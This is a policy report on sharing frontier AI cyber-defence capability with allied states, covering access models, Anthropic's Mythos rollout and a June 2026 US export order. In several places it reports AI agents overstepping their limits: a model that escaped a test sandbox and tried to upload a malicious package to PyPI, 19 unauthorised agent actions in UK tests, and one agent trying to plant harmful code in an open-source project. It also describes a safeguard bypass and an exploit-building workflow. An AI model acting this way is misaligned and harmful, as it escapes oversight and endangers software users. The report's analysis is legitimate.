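# Sharing defensive AI capability among allied and middle-power states

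## Defensive AI and the ways a state can be given it

Defensive AI capability is the use of AI to find and fix software flaws, detect intrusions and respond to attacks. The best tools for this are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States make them, and companies in China follow some months behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that these two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. This report calls them supplier states. In practice, every other country is a recipient state, meaning that it depends on the supplier states' companies for frontier models.

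Some recipient states have more to bargain with than others. A middle power is a state with diplomatic, economic or technical weight but no leading AI developer of its own. Japan and India are clear examples. France is less clear because the French company Mistral trains its own models, but it still qualifies because none of them ranks with the leaders. Access to frontier models for defence became an urgent issue in 2026, when the US developer Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and a US order in June then cut off foreign users of two later Anthropic models.

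### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

The flaws that matter most here are zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. A defender has to find the flaw, confirm it is real, report it to whoever maintains the software, wait for a patch and install it.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how their team at Anthropic used the model to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in roughly a paragraph, to look for a vulnerability. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-scoring files. Each copy read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to test the guess.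 A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced dozens of findings, including a 27-year-old bug.

Confirming flaws takes more human effort. Another copy of the model filtered out trivial reports, and professional testers checked the serious ones before anyone contacted the maintainers. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had initially rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating.

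The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. By convention the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By 22 May 2026 maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. That count probably slightly understates their progress, since the 90 days had mostly not run out and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. A patch protects nobody until the people running the software install it, and according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, for years this has taken weeks or months.

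An attacker needs the same first steps. To prove that a flaw is real, the model usually writes a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that triggers the flaw and is already the beginning of an attack. An attacker can keep the exploit instead of sending it to the maintainer, as a defender would. Even after a patch is published, machines that have not installed it are exposed, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build a working attack from one publicly known Linux flaw in half a day, for under $1,000.

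Defensive AI is dual use because the same capability serves both attack and defence. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. As Carlini and colleagues explain, its skill at exploiting flaws grew out of general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made it better at patching. The improvement was abrupt. The company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. A supplier therefore cannot provide a model that can repair software but cannot attack it. The supplier can put filters around the model, choose who gives it instructions, or share only the results.

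### A water operator that wants its software checked

A national water operator might want a check of the software that runs its pumps, moves its valves and doses its chemicals. Engineers call such systems operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing. Corman (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, described the water sector to the US House as particularly vulnerable to cyber operations. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* (2026), an unidentified group broke into several Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The group used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to scout the networks, write tools and try to obtain passwords.

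A water plant's software is harder to check than a web browser. Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, points out that control software stays in service much longer than ordinary software. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) explains that unexpected traffic alone can disrupt an industrial network, and that many operators cannot tolerate the interruption that testing or upgrading might cause. Whatever form of access the operator gets, it would therefore be unwise to run a model on the live plant. The model needs the source code, a copy of the system, or a good simulation to work on instead.

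### Six forms of access

A state can receive the capability in forms that differ mainly in how much control passes to the recipient.

| Form | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can take back | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and patches only | Repair the flaws that the supplier reports | Future findings; delivered patches stay | Reports of unrepaired flaws; the recipient's code |
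| Hosted access for vetted users | Direct the model at its own systems, within the supplier's limits | All use, within days or faster | Logins; the recipient's questions and code; the model's skills, through mass copying of its answers |
| Access for government testing | Measure what the model can do and prepare for it | The current test and any later one | Test results, including ways round the safeguards; the weights, if testers get that deep |
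| Model inside the recipient's facility | Use the model on sensitive systems without sending data abroad | Updates and support; the running copy only if the supplier holds a lock | The weights, through theft or an insider |
| The weights themselves | Run, alter and retrain the model | Later versions only | The whole model, with its safeguards removable |
| Chips and computing power | Run any model it already has, or train its own | Further sales, and any rented capacity | No model, though buyers can divert chips to others |

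With **output-only access**, the recipient gets a patch or an alert but cannot direct the model. Anthropic's reasoning in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) is that the riskiest behaviour comes from users who can steer a model themselves, and someone who receives only a list of suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit.

The water operator would probably receive defensive AI in this form through a security firm or the manufacturer of its control equipment. Anthropic now supplies models and on-site engineers to companies such as Dragos and Rockwell Automation, which use them to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic has not specified who pays for the computing and that it is unclear how the firms will install fixes without disrupting the utilities.

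The operator also has little say over what gets checked. Anthropic's scanning product covers code that the customer owns, and a water company seldom owns the code inside its controllers. If the manufacturer has no access to the model, the operator gets nothing. In May 2026, industrial suppliers were annoyed at being excluded from the first Mythos rollout, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Supplier states also tend to help their own operators first. The US government's Project Watershed 250 offers free security and AI tools to poorly funded water utilities, starting in Texas, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Any report the operator does receive lists vulnerabilities in the water system, so the operator has to keep it secure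 until they are all patched.

**Hosted access for vetted users.** The model stays on the supplier's servers, but the operator's own engineers can query it. Under Anthropic's published terms, only vetted organisations may use *Claude Mythos 5.2*, at prices from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). Vetted organisations get the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use, but with looser filters.

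The engineers can follow up a suspicion, submit a replacement for a faulty patch, or ask how two minor flaws might combine into a serious one. But by default, Anthropic keeps their questions and the model's answers for 30 days for safety monitoring, and these records would describe in detail where a country's water system is weak. Anthropic is preparing a way to store them on the customer's own infrastructure instead, and some existing customers are already exempt.

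The bigger worry is losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a government can withdraw a hosted model by administrative order, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy for the customer. Buying through a large cloud platform does not help, because the legal duty to comply falls on the company that supplies the model.

Sharing access also creates risks for the supplier. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of giving private evaluators access to closed models. Their ratings do not cover governments, but much of the mechanism is the same. For users who can only put questions to a model, they rate the risk of someone using prompts to bypass its safeguards as high. They rate the risks of stolen logins, accounts that stay open after the agreed period, and distillation, which means training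 a copy on a model's answers, as medium. Just Security reported that one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor, so each additional vetted organisation is another possible route for unauthorised access.

**Access for government testing.** Governments also test models to learn how dangerous they are. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Testers may only be able to question the model, or they may also have access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hurel and colleagues describe a trade-off in which deeper access makes an assessment more reliable but gives a thief more to take. The results are also sensitive because they record which safeguards failed.

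This form gives the water operator a warning but no repairs, though the warning could still be useful. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant far faster than a human expert could. A national testing institute with a similar simulation could tell the operator which defences to strengthen before criminals get models that capable. The institute could not give the model to the operator's engineers unless the developer agreed.

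The developer could install the model on machines in the recipient's own facility, so that the operator's network diagrams and code never leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for running licensed or open-weight models, for government and critical services, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which most middle powers could afford.

How much independence a state gains by running a supplier's model on its own premises depends on the installation. If the software must contact the supplier every week to renew its licence, the supplier can still cut off access, as it could with a hosted model. If not, a foreign government could order the updates stopped, but the installed copy would keep checking equipment such as pump controllers. The supplier worries that someone will steal the model's weights. Sealed hardware that runs the model without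 revealing its weights reduces that risk, but the supplier would still have to trust the hardware and the recipient's staff in a building it does not control.

A state that holds a model's weights can do whatever its machines allow, including retraining the model on the manuals for its own water controllers. The supplier cannot revoke a copy it has delivered. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model without asking the supplier, but these models are less capable than the leading ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. British and American government testers made that comparison with the American models' safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

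The results for industrial systems are less clear. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on targets such as water treatment software, and Sabin reports that the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts. Three models that Frenos counted as frontier succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%, while three of the ten succeeded about 90% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, so it is hard to tell whether the weaker frontier scores came from lower ability or from refusals. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which patch to install first, does not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", which seems about right for a water company whose attackers may have better AI.

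Giving a model's weights to a few trusted partners is risky because a leak from any one of them could make the weights public. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights were soon available on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

**Chips and computing power.** With chips alone, the water operator would still need a model and people who know both AI and pumps. But a model's weights are of little use without chips. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and needs a large installation to run. Selling chips is the easiest form of sharing for a developer to accept because it gives away no model, and the supplier state can attach conditions to the sale. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for its access. Installed chips keep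 working, but a state that needs more next year has to ask again.

### Who can refuse

The water operator needs three parties to agree, or at least not to object. One is the developer, which decides whom to vet and in what order. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised priority to essential infrastructure providers and said that future rounds would include organisations overseas, which would put a foreign water company fairly near the front of the queue.

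A developer's home government can overrule the developer's decisions about who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the US government approved it, and was still coordinating with the government over partners abroad.

The recipient's own government can also refuse. It might forbid its utilities to send control-system data to foreign servers, or keep foreign models out of critical systems altogether. The United States has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models at home. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a trade group that lobbied against such limits still accepted that models run by a company in a hostile country might deserve stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure. A cautious ministry in Europe or Asia could apply the same reasoning to American models.

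With hosted access, the developer, its government and the water operator's own government can each stop the work at any time. Once the weights are public, the developer and its government can no longer control the copies already downloaded, and only the operator's government can still keep the model away from the pumps.

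## How Anthropic chose which countries could use Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations on 7 April 2026, under Project Glasswing. Members were to scan their own software, and open-source code that others rely on, before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic named eleven other participants, all American: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

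Press counts of this first group range from about 40 to more than 50 organisations, partly because some reporters left out the named partners. Anthropic later put the number at roughly 50. The group was made up of organisations rather than countries, so a country's inclusion depended mostly on whether one of its organisations maintained software used around the world. American companies maintain a great deal of that software.

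Only the American and British governments had Mythos before June, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute received the model early and in April published an evaluation of its performance in simulated cyberattacks. Britain may have come ahead of other allies because it had a public body that could test the model and report on it, which few other governments could offer.

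Other governments received briefings at most. Australian agencies reportedly heard about the model but did not receive it, and in mid-May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's financial regulators. EU institutions had no access to Mythos throughout May, although OpenAI decided to share its own cyber model with the European Commission.

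### Washington's influence on the list

Before the launch, Anthropic briefed the US Commerce Department and CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The National Security Agency (NSA) received the model.

The NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, and it also defends American government systems. The Next Web wrote that the agency uses Mythos, and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported in April that the agency was testing it. Neither specified whether the purpose was attack or defence. Allied governments had good reason to care which it was, because an agency that spies through a software flaw loses its access when somebody patches it. Offensive use of Mythos would therefore work against the repairs that Glasswing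 members were making.

The NSA was using the model while its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, but the dispute continued.

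Three weeks after the launch, an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The official was worried about misuse, and also claimed that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without slowing the service to federal agencies, including the NSA. The computing argument should concern allies more, because it gave American agencies priority for a scarce service regardless of whether a foreign bank or hospital could keep its logins safe.

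The worry about misuse had some basis. According to The Next Web, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos on launch day through the vendor route that Just Security described. The breach supports stricter account controls more than a shorter list of members, because the vendor's access did not depend on how many members Anthropic had admitted.

### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200 organisations. That was well above the number the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic wrote that it had spent several weeks working with the US government, among others, but did not explain how it had overcome the objection.

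Anthropic said it chose new members that each maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first cohort had barely covered. Many were vendors whose code governments and other organisations use.

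A threshold of 100 million people makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few logins, but it works badly for a small country. In a country of ten million people, the software behind the tax office or hospital records would fall far short of the threshold, however vulnerable it was. The country would benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixed a flaw, but it could not use the model on systems that only it uses.

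Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. The reported list comes from the *Financial Times*, which cited a person familiar with the matter. TechCrunch's version, included in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, has fourteen names. Eight are European (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), three are Asian (India, Japan and South Korea), and the others are Australia, Canada and New Zealand. None is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. Anthropic's count is higher, so either some names are missing or the count includes the United States and Britain. According to Information Age, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also reportedly on the list.

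The evidence for Australia's inclusion is stronger than for the other countries. A spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence agency, welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and Australian companies, and Anthropic confirmed that Australian organisations would get access. The evidence for Canada's inclusion comes from the newspaper's source.

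Members invited on 2 June did not get access immediately because they first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5 to replace the Preview, again through Glasswing and "in collaboration with the US government", and within weeks a US export order cut off foreign users of the new version. Some early testers kept the older Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Even parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5 by late June, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

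### ENISA from offer to access

Press accounts most often confuse an offer of Mythos with access to it in the case of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA the model in June, but the two sides still had to agree on how the agency would use it securely. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes an ENISA source saying that access "has not yet been confirmed". Later that month, Constantin listed ENISA among those the export order had cut off, though it probably had little more than the offer to lose. In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that, after Washington lifted the order, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks to gain access.

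On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and "is now testing it", according to an AFP report published in The New Indian Express as *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was three months after Anthropic promised access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), and three months after selected partners got the same model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

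When ENISA received Mythos 5, it was no longer the newest version. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and ENISA did not get it, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The French site also noted that, just as ENISA received the model, Anthropic published an evaluation in which a badly configured test had let Mythos 5 reach the open internet and try to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The episode suggests that the European side had practical reasons to spend the summer negotiating secure handling.

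It is hard to tell whether European law sped up ENISA's access to Mythos. On 2 August the Commission gained full enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act, which Pisonero Hernández noted would let it demand access to models. ENISA had Mythos less than six weeks later. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, but a spokesman would say that whether or not the law had played a part.

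ENISA has access to Mythos for testing, so it can measure what the model can do and warn member states. Comparing Mythos with OpenAI's models, which ENISA already had, should help. This access does not let hospitals or grid operators in those states use the model.

### OpenAI's longer list

OpenAI responded to Glasswing within weeks by launching GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Everyone else could use a version with strong safeguards. The Next Web judged the cyber model less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, but OpenAI offered it to thousands of vetted defenders, while Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told American officials that this approach would give access to smaller organisations such as local water utilities.

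OpenAI vets security researchers as well as organisations, and government applicants go through the same process as commercial customers. In April the company demonstrated the model to about 50 cyber defenders from across the federal government. It also began briefing the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Axios, the briefings were meant to get the partners "vetted and signed up", so that month they received a demonstration and a way to apply.

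The European Commission got more access from OpenAI than from Anthropic. OpenAI gave it GPT-5.5-Cyber, the successor model, which the Commission was using in July while it waited for Mythos. By September, ENISA had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

For a recipient state, an application process open to thousands, like OpenAI's, is better than a list drawn up in private. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent April and May lobbying Anthropic for places. A ministry with no contacts in San Francisco is at a large disadvantage in that lobbying. But US officials' concerns also forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June, so even a vetted foreign customer depends on a company whose releases the US government can delay.

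### From a members' list to an application form

On 21 August Anthropic began giving many more organisations output-only access to Mythos, which it considered much less risky than letting them steer the model. Security companies could build Mythos 5 into products their customers already used, through an interface that ran the model on one defined task. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could also have Mythos 5 scan its code through the company's scanning product, Claude Security.

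In a Claude Security scan, the customer picks a code repository and gets back a list of flaws, each with a category, a severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The scan gives no other access to Mythos, so a customer that wants to work on a fix interactively must use whichever model it already has. This was a large change for a foreign ministry or utility, which no longer needed a place in Glasswing to have Mythos read its code, though it could not question the model itself.

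Anthropic widened direct access to Mythos on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had given vetted security teams looser filters on its weaker models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Until then, only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to Park's Korean summary of the change, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). The current rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sort applicants into three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

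| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

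Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and attest to controls such as multi-factor login, with stricter requirements in the higher tiers. Government teams can apply. Anthropic advises most operators of critical infrastructure to take Defense Access, so a foreign water company that could not get access in April can now apply and may get an answer in two days. The output-only rule still applies to firms that serve customers. A security company may use Mythos on a client's behalf if the client sees only finished work that the company's staff have reviewed, or build it into a defensive product that the client cannot direct. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients query the model.

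Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, and Anthropic's comparison table, as Park translated it, also lists allied governments there. The support rules now define that tier by the type of work rather than the type of applicant, and they require proof that Red Team Access is not enough. American officials discussed the model with Anthropic in April and worked with the company on the June expansion. By October they had a standing role in the review, so both they and Anthropic review the application of any allied government that wants the fewest restrictions.

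Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release on the 10th. As of December 2026, vetted security teams can use it through any of the three tiers, and Claude Security scans run on it. Vetted life scientists have a separate programme.

On 30 November Anthropic also opened Mythos to verified American public-sector defenders in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on work that falls under US arms-export rules. The arrangement does not cover allied defence ministries, which have plenty of equally sensitive work.

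### Whether a company should decide

Anthropic argued for starting with a small group because it expected other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. A head start of a few months would do the most good if it went to the people who maintain the most widely used code, because their patches also protect people who don't use the model. Opening Mythos to everyone would have required filters that could block attacks without blocking repairs. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built filters that were good enough.

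Some of the early members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen reviewed eight live systems in twelve days, a job the firm said would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These figures come from Anthropic and its customers, and they don't show how many flaws were fixed. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

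The same numbers also support the case of the governments that were left out. If one analyst can do in twelve days what takes a team months, then every month outside the programme puts a country at a disadvantage it did not choose. Chatham House argued that most governments and central banks risked becoming dependent on American firms for their security, and that keeping regulators from understanding the new capabilities did not reduce the uncertainty. The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of controlling such technology, so that they apply similar standards rather than having something imposed on them. His complaint applies at least as much to Washington's part in the decision as to Anthropic's.

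Part of Anthropic's argument also depends on how far ahead Mythos was. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. This suggests that some of what the excluded governments wanted was available elsewhere, but it does not show that small models could have replaced Mythos, because recognising a flaw that is already public is easier than finding it first.

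Their objection to a company making the decision seems to me the stronger one on procedure, whatever the merits of the list. Anthropic had customers to please, limited computing power to allocate and, by June, a stock-market listing to prepare. It needed some criterion and considered global reach, but nobody outside the United States could vote on that criterion or appeal against it. The October rules are an improvement, since applicants can at least read the requirements and try again after seven days. But Anthropic still writes the rules, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

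In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent third-party body bringing together companies and public institutions might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic still does the vetting, jointly with the US government for the top tier.

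## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked most security work. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. That Friday the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to any foreigner without a licence. The controls lasted 18 days, but some allied organisations waited much longer for Mythos 5.

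### Three letters in eighteen days

Amazon prompted the order by reporting that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

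Anthropic received the first letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for a named item. Under US export rules, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident counts as foreign, as does any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a hospital in Lyon, a Korean student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers.

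Americans could still legally use both models. But the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The company complied but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its other models stayed on. Lutnick had not mentioned the older Mythos Preview, so Dragos and Cisco were able to keep it.

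Two weeks of talks followed. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A French engineer at an American bank in the annex could use Mythos 5 again, but a French bank could not. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights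 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised US agencies early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. The filter also refuses more harmless coding requests from ordinary users everywhere.

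| Date in 2026 | Commerce Department's action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed institutions | Still off | Returning to more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Back the next day, worldwide | Partners abroad still waiting |

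### When allied users got Mythos 5

When it announced the end of the controls, Anthropic gave no date for its international partners, even though the licence requirement had gone.

ENISA's wait is the best documented. National Technology's *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that the agency met Anthropic on a Thursday in June and learned the next day that it would not get the model after all. It got the model in September, 90 days after the order, whereas the American institutions on Lutnick's list had waited two weeks.

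Britain's AI Security Institute had the model by August at the latest. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes tests of Mythos 5 that the institute reported some weeks before 1 September. This access was for evaluation, so it does not show when a British hospital or bank could use the model. For partners in the other countries that Anthropic reportedly chose in June, the clearest dates are the general ones. Anthropic opened output-only access on 21 August and applications for direct use on 6 October.

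British access then narrowed again without any export order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, although it gave comparable American bodies access, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to suit the administration. The institute's summer tests may offer a more ordinary explanation. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in those tests, which the institute ran with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project. Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations, and it says it is working to widen access to 5.1.

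### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this by publishing rules that apply to every exporter. An is-informed letter is quicker because it binds one company immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

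The letter also relied on the idea of a deemed export, which is how an export order could apply to foreigners inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5's reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for the second ground. But it finds no precedent for using a rule about a few hostile states to require a licence for everyone else, which in this case included New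 Zealand and the Netherlands.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three answers to the harder question of what, if anything, Anthropic exports when it answers a prompt from abroad.

The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect few people beyond the company's foreign employees. Some of those employees might be the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

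A second possibility is that the controlled technology is the models' output. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

The remaining possibility is that the order treats access itself as an export, which is how Anthropic read it. That reading conflicts with the department's past practice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule excludes merely potential access, since such access reveals nothing about the technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or source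 code.

The government's best reply is that someone who asks a model enough questions can distill it by training a copy on the answers. The law review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the compiled version as a deemed export. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, which has itself warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models on a large scale. Still, distillation takes a huge number of queries, which a Dutch utility checking its own code does not make.

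In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that lawmakers thought the department did not already have this power. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Congress must clearly authorise a step of this size. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February on similar reasoning.

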